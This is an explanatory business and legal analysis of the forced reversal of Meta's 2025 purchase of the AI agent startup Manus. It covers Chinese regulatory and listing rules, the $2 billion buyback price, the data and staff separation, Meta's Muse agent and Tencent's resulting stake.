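The size of the foreign stake could also have caused trouble, because the security review rules treat owning half of a company as control. Under the May plan, outside investors would have bought about half of Manus. If one foreign fund had supplied all of the $1 billion, its investment would probably have been reviewed by the office that had just cancelled Meta's purchase. The founders could have avoided this by including Chinese investors or by raising the money from several smaller foreign ones, although the rules also count strong influence over a company as control.

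The broader reading of the April order would have ruled out a joint venture with any foreign shareholders. The founders' interest in such a venture suggests that they read the order more narrowly, as a ban on Meta's acquisition, or expected regulators to make an exception.

Too much Chinese ownership carried a different risk, because Manus could have lost access to Claude under Anthropic's ownership rule. The June plan named only Chinese buyers. Neither Bloomberg's report nor the accounts of The Information's report explain how Manus would keep access to Claude, or which model it would use instead.

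### The listing rules

Hong Kong was an attractive place to list. Companies raised $37 billion there through IPOs in 2025, 231 percent more than the year before, according to Khaleej Times. But a company with its main operations in China also needs clearance from the mainland's securities regulator, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC).

Until the current rules took effect on March 31, 2023, Chinese companies with overseas holding structures could list abroad without the CSRC's approval. Now both mainland companies and red chips must file documents with the CSRC within three days of applying to list, and the CSRC reviews them within 20 working days, according to Mondaq's *The Implementation Of China's Trial Measures For The Administration Of Overseas Issuance*. The rules prohibit listings that may endanger national security. Some companies, including internet companies, may also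 need a security review or clearance from other agencies before they file. A joint venture would therefore not have let Manus avoid this process, and Manus could hardly have applied while it was still in breach of a security order.

In March 2026, two months before the founders' plan became public, the CSRC made red-chip listings harder. It confirmed that it had told some red-chip companies to unwind their offshore structures, according to CNA's *China restricts some overseas-incorporated firms from Hong Kong IPOs*. The CSRC said it examines whether such a structure is necessary and legal, "particularly whether such structures were built after the measures took effect". It also said it had cleared five red-chip companies since December, so this was not yet a complete ban. Khaleej Times reported that three people had told Reuters the policy came from the NDRC, which also handled the Manus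 case. They said the agency acted because it was worried about how red-chip companies used the money they raised.

The emphasis on new structures was bad for Manus because at least one part of its structure, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, was a few months newer than the rules. The regulator went further in November, when it reportedly told law firms that red chips established after the 2023 rules must move their registration to China before listing abroad. It had approved six red-chip listings in Hong Kong so far that year, against 50 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China*.

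The listing rules cover overseas companies whose main operations are in China. They put substance over form, the same principle that Chinese lawyers used to defend the April order. Manus had moved to Singapore, so it could in theory have argued that the rules did not apply to it, but after that order few banks or lawyers would have wanted to take it public on that argument.

Two other AI companies faced a similar choice that spring. StepFun, in Shanghai, was unwinding its overseas entities and moving its capital into China, a process that could take months and have "significant tax implications", according to Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal*. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, was still deciding whether to dismantle its structure, according to Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026). According to an AI-generated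 digest published with Caixin's article, the process would take six to 12 months, plus reviews, and Moonshot, which had raised $2.2 billion offshore, would have to renegotiate complicated terms with its investors.

Manus had an advantage here because it had only one owner. Moonshot would have to persuade each of its offshore investors to exchange their shares for shares in a Chinese company, while the buyers of Manus could agree on a Chinese structure among themselves before investing. They would still have had to move contracts, technology and perhaps staff from Singapore to the new company, and possibly pay tax on the transfer.

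### The rules on American money

A fund can invest in dollars without being American, and this distinction mattered more after April. In the weeks before April 24, the NDRC and other agencies told several private technology companies to reject capital of US origin unless the government explicitly approved it, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Moonshot and StepFun were among them. Regulators had also decided that ByteDance should not let American investors buy existing shares without approval. (Reuters corrected its summary on this point, having first written that regulators had "told" ByteDance about the restriction.)

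Bloomberg's sources linked these instructions directly to the sale of Manus and said they were meant to keep American investors from taking stakes in sensitive industries. The NDRC and the Commerce Ministry did not respond to requests for comment, and nobody has published the text of the guidance, so it is hard to know how strictly it applied. As Bloomberg described it, American investors needed permission but were not banned outright. No report says that Manus itself received the instruction, but a joint venture registered in China would have been the kind of company that received it, and after the sale to Meta it could not expect lenient treatment.

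The phrase "capital of US origin" could also cover more than money from American firms. Bloomberg noted that American pension funds and university endowments have supplied much of the venture money in China's technology industry. Even a fund managed in Beijing may therefore be investing American money. That could have affected HSG and ZhenFund if their new money came from dollar funds with American backers, but no one has reported where it would come from.

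American investors also had to consider US rules on investing in Chinese AI. An investor in a joint venture registered in China could not have pointed to a Cayman parent company, as Benchmark's lawyers had done in 2025. So the structure was open to dollar investors but difficult for American ones. No source connects either country's rules to Benchmark's decision or exclusion.

The table compares the two plans as the press first reported them.

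| | Founders' plan | Investors' plan |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao, with unnamed outside investors | HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, without Benchmark |
| Money | About $1 billion from outside, at a valuation of at least $2 billion; possibly the founders' own money for the rest | $2 billion; HSG and ZhenFund considering fresh capital |
| Structure | Joint venture in China, then a Hong Kong listing | Joint venture in China, then a Hong Kong listing |
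| Source | Bloomberg, May 21, from people familiar with the matter | The Information, June 18, from two people with direct knowledge |
| Confirmation | None from the companies; Reuters could not verify it | None from the companies; Reuters could not verify it in June, but its own sources described a similar purchase in July |

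## What the $2 billion price meant for each side

Manus's former investors bought the company back for $2 billion, Caixin Global reported in August 2026. The founders also bought shares, at the same valuation as in Meta's purchase, according to Bloomberg reporting in The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*. Most of the buyers had sold to Meta at that price, so for them the buyback mainly restored what they had owned before. The buyers probably paid less than an outsider would have, because Manus's revenue had grown several times over since December.

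### The revenue figures

Four figures appear in the coverage, and they measure different things.

| Date | Amount | What it measures | Who gave it | $2 billion as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over $100 million | Annual recurring revenue, from subscriptions | Manus | About 20 |
| December 2025 | Over $125 million | Total run rate, including usage fees and other revenue | Manus | About 16 |
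| May 2026 | About $1 billion | Projected revenue for 2026 | Bloomberg's sources | About 2 |
| June 2026 | $400 million to $500 million | Run rate | The Information's sources | 4 to 5 |

Recurring revenue is the most dependable part of a run rate because subscribers keep paying until they cancel, while usage fees can drop as soon as customers give the agent less work. When a company is growing quickly, its annualized recurring revenue and its total run rate both far exceed what it earned over the past year. A company that grows by 20 percent a month and reaches a run rate of $450 million has taken in only about $200 million over the previous 12 months. A price of $2 billion is about 10 times that revenue.

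The multiple of 2 is of little use to a buyer because it is based on a forecast of $1 billion. That forecast looks too high for revenue earned within 2026, and may have been a target for the run rate at the end of the year.

It isn't clear whether the June figure covers subscriptions alone. Reuters, summarizing The Information, calls it an annualized revenue run rate but compares it with Manus's subscription figure of $100 million at the time of the sale. The Financial Times reported in July that *annual recurring revenue* had neared $500 million, according to Entrepreneur's *Tencent Eyes Largest Individual Stake in Manus*. The Information and the Financial Times may have had the same source. Neither Manus nor Meta has confirmed the number.

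Manus's own statements also need some care. In August 2025, Ji Yichao said the run rate was $90 million and "about to hit $100 million", as zhangxinyue reported in *AI Agent Startup Manus Reports Nearly $100 Million Run Rate* (2025). Four months later it was about $125 million. That is fast growth by most standards, but a reader of the August statement might have expected more.

### Was it cheap?

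The simplest way to argue that the buyers got Manus cheaply is to apply the December multiples to the June figure of $400 million to $500 million. If that figure was a total run rate, the comparable multiple is 16, which values Manus at $6.4 billion to $8 billion. If it covered subscriptions alone, the comparable multiple is 20, which gives $8 billion to $10 billion. In either case, the buyers would have paid less than a third of what Manus was worth.

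But a buyer who pays 16 times the current run rate is paying for growth that has not happened yet. In December Manus said it was growing by more than 20 percent a month. At exactly 20 percent, a run rate of $125 million becomes about $373 million in six months. A buyer who believed in that growth was therefore paying only about 5.4 times the run rate it expected in June. Manus then slightly exceeded that projected run rate.

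Multiples normally fall when growth slows, so Manus would have needed similar growth prospects, from a base three or four times as large, to be worth 16 times its run rate again in June. Its backers don't seem to have expected that. If the $1 billion projection was for the run rate at the end of 2026, it implied growth of about 12 to 16 percent a month in the second half of the year, down from 21 to 26 percent in the first half.

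Some of the growth may also have depended on Meta. After the purchase, Meta quickly built Manus into its own platform, including its advertising systems, according to the Russian business site Inc.'s summary of the Financial Times report. Entrepreneur writes that a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times it was uncertain whether Manus could keep up its growth outside Meta.

Nobody has published a breakdown of how much Meta contributed to Manus's June run rate, but the earlier figures allow a rough estimate. If Manus had kept growing by 20 percent a month on its own, it would have reached about $373 million in June. At its average pace from August to December, a little under 9 percent a month, it would have reached about $205 million. Meta's contribution could therefore be anywhere from about $30 million to about $300 million. The buyers risked losing little revenue in the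 separation if the low estimate is right, but more than half of it if the high one is.

A third problem is that all of these numbers are unaudited. An auditor would check, for example, whether Manus counted discounted or trial subscriptions at full price, or included payments from Meta. Buyers who had been involved with Manus until December knew it better than most, but it was part of Meta from January to June.

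Revenue is also a poor guide to profit, because Manus has to pay for the models its agent runs on. At the time of the sale, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz compared AI companies by gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the service. He estimated that Manus kept 50 percent of its revenue as gross profit, compared with 71 or 72 percent at listed software companies. Using a price of $2.5 billion, he put the purchase at 50 times annual gross profit. The same calculation gave 67 for Anthropic, 24 for Together AI, which rents out computing for AI models, and 20 for DeepSeek.

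If Manus still had a 50 percent margin in June, its annualized gross profit was $200 million to $250 million, and the buyback price was 8 to 10 times that. That multiple is at most half of DeepSeek's, which is the lowest of those three. So the price still looks low after allowing for the cost of the models, although the margin is an outsider's estimate and could have changed as usage grew.

A better test of the price came in September, when Manus was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $4 billion, according to The Business Times. That was twice the buyback price, but only 8 to 10 times the June run rate, about half the December multiples. The new investors would also be taking less risk, since by then Manus had separated from Meta and satisfied, or nearly satisfied, the regulators. A fair price in June or July was therefore probably between $2 billion and $4 billion. The buyers got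 a discount, but a much smaller one than the $4.4 billion to $8 billion that the December multiples suggest.

### Why the price did not rise

Although Manus had tripled its revenue, Meta could not hold out for long for a higher price because China had ordered it to give the company up. Nor could it easily invite other bidders to push up the price. The Business Times reports that regulators blocked an earlier attempt to bring in new investors because they regarded the buyback as a strict return to the original state.

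Reusing the old $2 billion price also made the negotiation simpler, because any other figure would have required Meta, the founders and several investors to agree on what Manus was worth, how much of its growth Meta had caused, and how much the separation would cost. In July one of Reuters' two sources gave the price as "no less than $2 billion", which suggests that Meta may still have been able to get slightly more, or at least that it would not accept less.

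The regulators' position weighs against the idea that China arranged a bargain for Tencent and the other Chinese buyers. Restoring the original state implies paying the original price, whether the company's value has risen or fallen. If Manus's revenue had collapsed under Meta, the same principle would have required the former owners to pay $2 billion for a failing business.

### Meta

The original price was never certain. If Meta paid $2 billion in December, it got its money back. If it paid $2.5 billion, the press estimate that Chambers cites, it lost $500 million, and if it paid $3 billion, the top of the range that Reuters reported at the time, it lost $1 billion. The higher estimates may include money set aside to keep Manus's staff, which buyers normally pay out over several years. If so, Meta had probably not yet spent much of that money, and its loss would be smaller.

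Meta also went without the $2 billion for about seven months. At an interest rate of 4 percent a year, that cost it about $47 million. Meta may have recovered some of this from Manus, which probably took in more than $100 million while Meta owned it, but no one has reported whether Manus made a profit or, if it did, whether Meta kept it.

The cost of integration is harder to estimate. Meta had already integrated Manus's operations when the order came, as the law firm O'Melveny noted in *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), and had moved the staff into its Singapore offices. Meta paid to combine the two companies and then to separate them, and its engineers could have spent that time on other work. Meta has not put a figure on these costs.

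Meta also gave up a gain, since on the September valuation it sold a company worth $4 billion for half that amount. But Meta had bought Manus to use the agent in its own products, not to resell it. When it announced the purchase, it said it would "scale this service to many more businesses", according to Jacobs (2025), in *Meta makes $2 billion bet on agentic AI with Manus acquisition*. It lost a working agent and the team that built it while it was trying to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. These could be worth more or less to Meta than $2 billion, and an investor's valuation of Manus as an independent company doesn't help much in deciding which.

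None of these amounts is large for Meta. Meta (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $60.8 billion, so $2 billion is about three days of sales. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's shares rose 0.5 percent on the day of China's order. Shareholders either expected Meta to recover the money or did not think it mattered much.

### The returning investors

An investor that owned 10 percent of Manus before the sale would have received $200 million from Meta in December, at the $2 billion price, and paid $200 million in the summer to get the same stake back. The buyback would have left the investor where it would have been if it had never sold, with a tenth of the company and no extra cash. On its own, the repurchase looks like a very good deal because Manus had at least three times the revenue by then, but the investor would also have benefited from that growth by keeping its stake.

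The former owners bought Manus back at an old price because they had sold it at that price, which is the main weakness in the claim that they got it cheaply. Manus's growth between the sale and the buyback passed from Meta to them, but they would have had that growth anyway if they had never sold, except for any part Meta caused. A buyer made a real gain only on shares beyond those it had sold. The Business Times reports that Tencent bought the portion that had belonged to Benchmark.

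The calculation is more complicated for HSG and ZhenFund, which may have distributed Meta's money to their funds' investors before they knew they would need it again. Some fund agreements let managers recall such payments, usually up to a limit and for a limited time. Otherwise, a firm has to use a newer fund or raise more money, which would explain why the two firms were considering fresh capital.

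If a newer fund bought the shares, the old fund's backers kept their profit from December but missed the growth that followed, while the new fund's backers bought in at $2 billion, with much less room for the price to rise. A stake bought at Manus's valuation of about $100 million before Benchmark's investment would have returned up to 20 times its cost at the sale to Meta. Buying back the same stake at $2 billion takes 20 times as much money and returns twice its cost if Manus is worth $4 billion, which would still be an excellent result over a few months.

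Investing again also carried risks that the December sale had removed. Manus had to become independent again without Meta's distribution, and it does not train its own base models. The Business Times points out that competing general models such as Claude and Moonshot's Kimi can increasingly do the same desktop tasks. HSG and ZhenFund reinvested even though they could reasonably have kept their cash, which suggests that they thought $2 billion was a low price, valued good relations with the founders and the Chinese authorities, or both.

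Tencent had an easier time because, as an operating company, it could invest its own money without having to ask backers for it a second time.

### Benchmark

Benchmark made a profit and had no further exposure. In April 2025 it led a round at a valuation of about $500 million, in which the investors together bought at most 15 percent of Manus. At the $2 billion price, that stake was worth up to $300 million.

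Other investors joined the round, so that figure is a maximum unless Benchmark also bought shares from existing holders. For example, if Benchmark had supplied $50 million of the $75 million, it would have owned 10 percent and received $200 million.

Whatever the size of its stake, Benchmark would have made four times its money in eight months, since $2 billion is four times a valuation of $500 million. If the $500 million did not include the new cash, the company was worth $575 million after the round, and the return was about 3.5 times. Both figures fit Bloomberg's statement that Benchmark left with a "multi-fold return".

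Benchmark kept a certain fourfold gain by staying out of the buyback, but gave up any later increase. If its stake was worth $300 million at the sale, it would have been worth about $600 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Staying out was still not an obvious mistake. To take part, Benchmark would have had to ask its backers to return money it had already paid them, then put that money into a company that might soon be registered in China, while American politicians were still unhappy about its first investment.

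The $300 million also limits how much Tencent can have gained from Benchmark's departure. If Tencent paid up to that amount for Benchmark's shares and Manus then doubled in value, Tencent made up to $300 million on paper. That is a good return, but a small fraction of the gain that the December multiples seem to imply for the buyers as a group.

### The founders and staff

The reports give neither the amounts Meta paid Manus's founders nor the terms. Jacobs, citing The Wall Street Journal's sources, writes that Xiao was to report to Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer, so Meta may well have held back part of his payment to keep him.

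How Meta paid the founders in December affected how they could fund the shares they bought back in the summer. If Meta had paid them entirely in cash, they could return the money and recover their shares, like the 10 percent investor. If it had paid them partly in Meta stock that they would receive over several years, they had less cash than their old shares now cost. They would then have had to borrow, get a discount from the other buyers, or accept a smaller stake than before. No published account settles which happened.

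It is just as unclear how the roughly 100 employees fared. Startups commonly give staff stock options, and an acquirer often replaces the options they have not yet earned with its own stock. Employees who joined Meta on those terms would have lost their unearned Meta stock when they left, and would have wanted new Manus shares to replace it. The buyers may therefore have had to set aside part of the company for staff, leaving less for everyone else. It is also not known whether any employees had to repay money they had already received. Meta would have had little reason to pursue engineers for small sums, but more reason to seek repayment from the founders and large shareholders.

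### Two earlier forced sales

Governments have forced companies to sell businesses they had already bought, with very different results for the sellers.

| Business | Seller | Price paid | Price received | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grindr | Beijing Kunlun Tech | $245 million in two stages, 2016 and 2018 | $608.5 million in 2020, for 98.6 percent | About 13 months allowed |
| Giphy | Meta | A reported $400 million in 2020 | $53 million in 2023 | Sale announced about seven months after the final decision |
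| Manus | Meta | A reported $2 billion or more in 2025 | A reported $2 billion in 2026 | "Several weeks" at first, according to The Wall Street Journal |

The sale of Grindr, an American dating app for gay men, is the closest match to the Manus buyback, with the countries reversed. Kunlun, a Chinese games company, bought about 60 percent of Grindr for $93 million in 2016 and the rest for $152 million in 2018. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, later objected to a Chinese company owning sensitive data about Americans. In May 2019 Kunlun agreed to sell Grindr by the end of June 2020. It sold the app to a group of American investors just before the deadline, for about two and a half times what it had paid.

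By contrast, Meta recovered about 13 percent of what it had reportedly paid for Giphy, a library of short animated images. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Meta's ownership would harm competition in social media and advertising, and in October 2022 it confirmed its order that Meta sell the company. Meta sold Giphy to the image company Shutterstock in May 2023. Giphy had very little revenue by then, and technology valuations had fallen since 2020. The regulator normally keeps its deadlines for such sales confidential, because buyers who know the date can wait until the seller is desperate.

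A forced seller can evidently make a large profit or lose nearly everything, depending mostly on how the business has done since the seller bought it. Meta might therefore have expected a profit on Manus, whose revenue had grown so much. But Meta reportedly had only a few weeks at first, and the Chinese regulators would not allow new investors, whereas Kunlun had more than a year and could sell to any buyer the American government would accept.

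Kunlun sold Grindr and Meta sold Giphy to new owners, who had to decide what the businesses were worth at the time. The buyers of Manus were mostly people who had sold it seven months earlier. The Grindr sale therefore suggests what Meta might have earned from an open sale of Manus, but it can't show that $2 billion was an unfair price for reversing the deal. Meta's loss on Giphy shows that a full refund was far from guaranteed.

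## Separating Manus from Meta's staff, systems and data (June to September 2026)

Chinese law required the parties to restore the situation that existed before Meta invested. A buyback could return the shares and repay Meta, but Manus's staff would still be in Meta's offices and its technology in Meta's products, so the parties also had to separate people, software and data.

Meta could start separating the companies before anyone had agreed to buy Manus, because it controlled both. Bloomberg reported the first measures in June, while the founders were still looking for money. Manus announced its return to independence on September 1.

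### How far integration had gone

Meta had owned Manus for about four months when China issued its order. By spring, Meta had moved Manus's employees into its Singapore offices and Manus's executives into its AI team. The employees also had Meta corporate accounts, according to South China Morning Post reporting cited in eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026).

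*China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that Meta began adding Manus technology to its chatbots and to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp soon after it announced the deal. Meta also added Manus to its advertising tools, according to the online marketing site PPC Land (2026). Meta's employees used the agent for internal projects.

Some of these links are much harder to undo than others. Manus customers could connect the agent to Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to buy and manage advertising on Meta's platforms. Two unrelated companies can offer a connection like that, and either can switch it off. Removing Manus code from Meta's chatbots would take much more work, because engineers would first have to find everything that depended on it. The press accounts mostly say that Meta "integrated" Manus, but not how much of its code ran inside Meta's products.

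### The June firewall

Fan and Griffin's *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, published by Bloomberg on June 11, reported that Meta had completed an operational split from Manus and stopped sharing data with it. Since the start of the month, Meta had barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems. Meta employees could no longer use Manus tools for internal work. In an internal memo seen by Bloomberg, Meta told them to move existing Manus projects onto its own systems and not to start new ones.

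Bloomberg's information came from the memo and from people who asked for anonymity because they were discussing private decisions. Its report does not quote any public statement by Meta. Some accounts wrongly treat the news as a public announcement by the company. Barchart (2026), for example, writes that Meta's share price fell slightly after "the announcement".

The memo also used the word "sunsetting", which normally means closing a product down, but the instructions that Bloomberg described covered only Meta's internal use of Manus. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) repeats the word without qualification, which could easily lead readers to conclude that Manus was about to shut. Manus was still serving customers and had added features since April, including data from the web analytics company Similarweb and functions from Shopify, which makes software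 for online shops. The founders were also trying to buy the business, which would have made little sense if Meta had been closing it.

The "completed" split left some links in place. Manus customers could still connect the agent to Ads Manager and Instagram that week, as Fan and Griffin noted, so some data could still pass between the companies at a customer's request. They did not say that Manus's staff had left Meta's offices. Meta had closed off its internal systems about five weeks after the order, but it still owned Manus.

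Moving projects off Manus, as instructed, would have removed Meta's own material, which Manus's next owners had no right to see. But it would also have put any software or websites that employees had built with the agent onto Meta's systems. Meta presumably owned that output, as any customer would, and it would not normally contain the agent's own code.

### The August data deletion

On August 11 Manus told its users that it would soon be independent again and would have to delete some of their data. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) said the deletion covered data that "certain users" had generated on or after December 29, 2025, the day Meta acquired the company. These users could save their data beforehand and load it back afterward, while everyone else could keep using Manus as usual.

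The timetable, in Singapore time, was:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 11 | Manus began notifying users and opened the backup tool |
| August 23, 7:59 a.m. | Backups closed |
| August 23, 8:00 a.m., to August 25, 7:59 a.m. | Manus deleted the data, and the users concerned could not log in |
| August 25, 8:00 a.m. | Users could begin restoring their backups, with no final deadline |

The cut-off was set in Pacific time, the time zone of Meta's headquarters. Manus said it also suspended customer support by email and chat during the 48 hours of deletion.

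How much a user lost depended on when they had opened the account and started paying. Manus' *Service Change Overview* (2026) sets out the rules for individual users:

| Account | Data deleted | Paid subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Opened before December 29, with no subscription or one that began before that date | Tasks created or updated since December 29, and connections to outside services | Continued, with free credits worth one month |
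| Opened before December 29, with a subscription that began on or after that date | Tasks created or updated since December 29, and connections to outside services | Cancelled with a partial refund; free use until the deletion |
| Opened on or after December 29, or with an email address or other user details changed since then | The whole account | Cancelled with a partial refund; free use until the deletion |

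These rules covered more data than the public notice suggested. Someone who joined in 2025 and changed their email address in January 2026 would lose the whole account, apparently including tasks from before the acquisition. A task from 2025 would also be deleted if the user had updated it in 2026.

Users had to make the backups themselves. The file with their tasks could run to tens of gigabytes, and Manus recommended sending it straight to Google Drive or OneDrive. Users whose whole account was due for deletion also needed a small second file to prove their identity before they could restore their tasks. Manus promised to email this file to anyone who had not made one by the deadline, but would not back up their tasks, according to the backup instructions in its *Service Change Overview*. Anyone who logged in only through Facebook had to add another login method first, because Manus was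 ending Facebook login.

Only the owner of a team account could back up its data, and if Manus had to delete the owner's account, it deleted the whole team's account too. Other members could therefore lose their work because the owner had missed the deadline.

Manus did not say how many people this affected, but in the places where the rules applied, it probably had to cancel a large share of its subscriptions and persuade those customers to sign up again. Its run rate had reportedly grown three- to fourfold between December and June, so about 70 to 75 percent of the June figure was new since the acquisition, though some of that growth may have come from older customers spending more. Manus had also stopped selling new subscriptions in those places on August 11.

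### Why only some users?

Manus said it was deleting the data because it was separating from Meta and had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions". It added that there had been no security incident and that it stored its data in the United States and Singapore. Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026) pointed out while the deletion was under way that Manus had named neither the jurisdictions nor the legal requirement.

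China's order would explain the cut-off date, since the parties had to restore the situation before Meta's investment, but it fits the rest of the arrangement badly. If China had wanted to erase everything from the months under Meta, Manus would have had to delete all its users' data, and it could hardly have invited them to load the same data back two days later. The Help Center also refers to "affected regions", and Manus did not sell its agent in China.

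Users had the chance to restore their data, which suggests that the legal problem was how the data reached the newly independent company, since Manus could hold the same files again once users supplied them. Accounts, subscriptions and tasks from the Meta period ended, and users started again with Manus under its new ownership. Privacy or data security laws outside China could have required something like this. For example, American rules that took effect in 2025 restrict transfers of large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data to Chinese-owned companies. This is only a possible explanation, and Manus has not said which country's rules it was following.

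The notice also covered only data in Manus accounts. It did not mention copies that Meta might have made between December and June, when the two companies were still sharing data. The deletion therefore can't show whether Meta removed Manus data from its own systems.

### Independence on September 1

In a short statement on September 1, Manus wrote that it had "formally resumed independent operations". It also said that its founding team would continue to lead it, thanked users for their patience, and called itself an "independent agent lab". Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reported the news the next day.

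The statement did not mention Meta, China's order, the price or the new owners. It confirmed that Manus was running itself again, but not who held the shares by then or whether the review office was satisfied with the separation. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, linked the return to the April order, but all the official comments in its article were from April.

### Code, know-how and people

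Manus's code was probably easier to separate than what people had learned from it. Meta could search its systems for copies, delete them, and have an outside auditor check the result. Software that Meta's engineers had written after studying Manus would be harder to deal with, because it might use the same solutions without copying any code. Tom's Hardware's *After spat with Chinese gov't, Meta cuts AI Manus off* pointed out that nobody can take back know-how once people have it, and reported that in June Meta had not said how it would prove that Manus technology was out of its systems.

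Companies sometimes handle this with a "clean room", in which the engineers who write a new product have never seen the old one. This works best if the company sets it up before the engineers mix. Manus's staff had already spent months in Meta's offices, with access to its internal systems, so each side had learned about the other.

Know-how was also a large part of what Meta had bought, because Manus mostly built the software around other companies' models. Much of the value of such software is in knowing which designs work and which fail, and engineers can remember that without keeping any files.

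Staff could also choose to stay at Meta. Neither China nor the buyers could easily force an engineer in Singapore or San Francisco to rejoin Manus, and Meta could offer high pay and a large research budget. The founders did return, which probably encouraged others to follow. None of the coverage gives the number of employees who returned or stayed.

The two companies have not published how they divided the intellectual property either. After Manus became independent again, the Taiwanese news site udn reported in *拓陸市場？Manus創始人肖弘在北京成立新公司* (2026) that Manus's announcements had not disclosed this, the company's ownership structure or its financing.

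Who owns the code probably depends on whether it was written before or after the sale. Meta bought Manus by buying its shares, so the older code would normally have stayed with a Manus company and gone back to the buyers with that company. If Meta had moved the rights to one of its other subsidiaries, it would have had to transfer them back.

If Manus's engineers had signed new contracts with Meta, Meta would have owned the code they wrote under those contracts in 2026 by default, because employers usually own what their staff write at work. The parties would then have had to agree whether Meta would transfer the rights to Manus, keep them and give Manus a license, or transfer them and keep a license for itself. Manus has continued to run and update its product since September, so it must have the rights it needs for that. Meta may also have kept some rights, although a license for Meta would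 have been hard to reconcile with an order to restore the earlier situation.

### Meta's own agent, Muse

On September 8, a week after Manus became independent, Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. Users give it a task or a long-term goal, and it can open a browser, fill out forms, send emails and book travel. It asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a purchase. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

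Muse seems similar to Manus, which also uses virtual computers to carry out whole tasks, and users on Reddit and elsewhere soon asked whether the two were related. According to *Manus续了一命* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business site Huxiu, no public evidence shows that Muse uses Manus technology.

The suspicion rests mainly on timing. According to Huxiu, Meta has said that it began developing and using Muse internally in early 2026. Meta was also integrating Manus then, and its employees could use Manus for their own projects until the separation. People who worked on Muse could have tried Manus, and perhaps talked to the engineers who built it. But this shows only that they had an opportunity to borrow code or ideas, and anyone with a Manus subscription could also have studied how the product behaved.

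The similarity of the products is also weak evidence. An agent that browses the web and runs code needs a computer, and a virtual one in the cloud is an obvious choice because it can keep working after the user closes the app. Muse runs on Meta's own model, Muse Spark, while Manus had run mainly on Claude, so if Meta did reuse anything, it was more likely the software around the model.

In its launch text, Meta says it designed Muse "from the ground up" for safety, security, privacy and wide availability. Huxiu takes this as a claim that Meta developed Muse independently, but the phrase describes design goals and does not rule out the use of earlier code. The text does not mention Manus.

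Meta had other sources for its work on agents. In March 2026, a month before China's order, it hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a startup that helped people create their own agents. They joined the group led by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, to work on agents, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026). Meta modeled its Muse agent on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*.

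Both Fox Business and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describe Muse as long planned, so it was probably not a hurried replacement for Manus. Meta had bought Manus partly to put an agent into its consumer products, but by the time Meta launched Muse, Manus was a competitor. Manus released its own personal agent, Cue, 20 days later.

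## Tencent's part and the change of ownership (July to September 2026)

In July 2026 Tencent took the lead in the plan to buy back Manus. The June reports had named Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund as the buyers, without giving any buyer's share. By August 12 a person close to Manus had told Caixin Global that the former investors had bought the company back and that Tencent was now its largest shareholder. Manus later confirmed part of this account, but none of the coverage cites a statement by Manus, Meta or Tencent confirming the price.

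### Tencent takes the lead

The first report was the Financial Times' *Tencent leads deal to unwind Meta's $2bn Manus acquisition* (2026), published on July 10. Manus's management and most of its earlier investors were discussing a joint purchase at the $2 billion valuation, according to a summary by the Russian business site Инк (Inc.). New investors could still join, and Benchmark and some other former backers did not plan to take part.

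Bloomberg's sources gave much the same account, saying that Tencent was leading the talks and would become the "largest external shareholder", according to The Star's *Tencent in talks to acquire large stake in Manus* (2026). Tencent and Meta did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. Reuters' sources also said Tencent would probably become the largest shareholder, but gave a price of at least $2 billion. The three news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people, since only a few firms were negotiating.

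The founders' May plan and the investors' June plan seem to have merged by this point, because management was now taking part alongside the old investors. But the deal was not finished. Инк reported that Meta and Manus had not yet completed their formal financial separation.

Tencent's shares fell 2 percent in Hong Kong after the news. Tencent is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the drop reduced its market value by several times the price of Manus, and investors were probably also reacting to other things.

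### The largest shareholder can hold a minority

*Tencent moves to buy majority stake in Manus*, published by The Decoder, wrongly describes Tencent's stake as a majority. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that Tencent would be the largest single shareholder but would remain a minority shareholder, owning less than half of the company.

No report gives the size of Tencent's stake in Manus. Judging by the earlier figures, Benchmark and Tencent each probably held less than 15 percent before the sale to Meta. If Tencent bought back its own shares and took over Benchmark's, it would have ended up with less than 30 percent, at a cost of less than $600 million. Its stake could be larger if Benchmark had also bought existing shares, or if Tencent took over the stakes of other investors who stayed out.

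Bloomberg calls Tencent the largest "external" shareholder, while Caixin Global calls it the largest shareholder. The difference may matter because Xiao Hong could own more than Tencent. He reportedly held 28 percent of the original Beijing company. If he held the same share of the whole business and Benchmark's round then diluted it, he had about 24 percent when Meta bought Manus. Suppose Benchmark had 12 percent and Tencent had 9 percent. If Tencent held the combined 21 percent after the buyback, it would be the largest outside investor but would still own less than Xiao, as long as he bought back all his shares.

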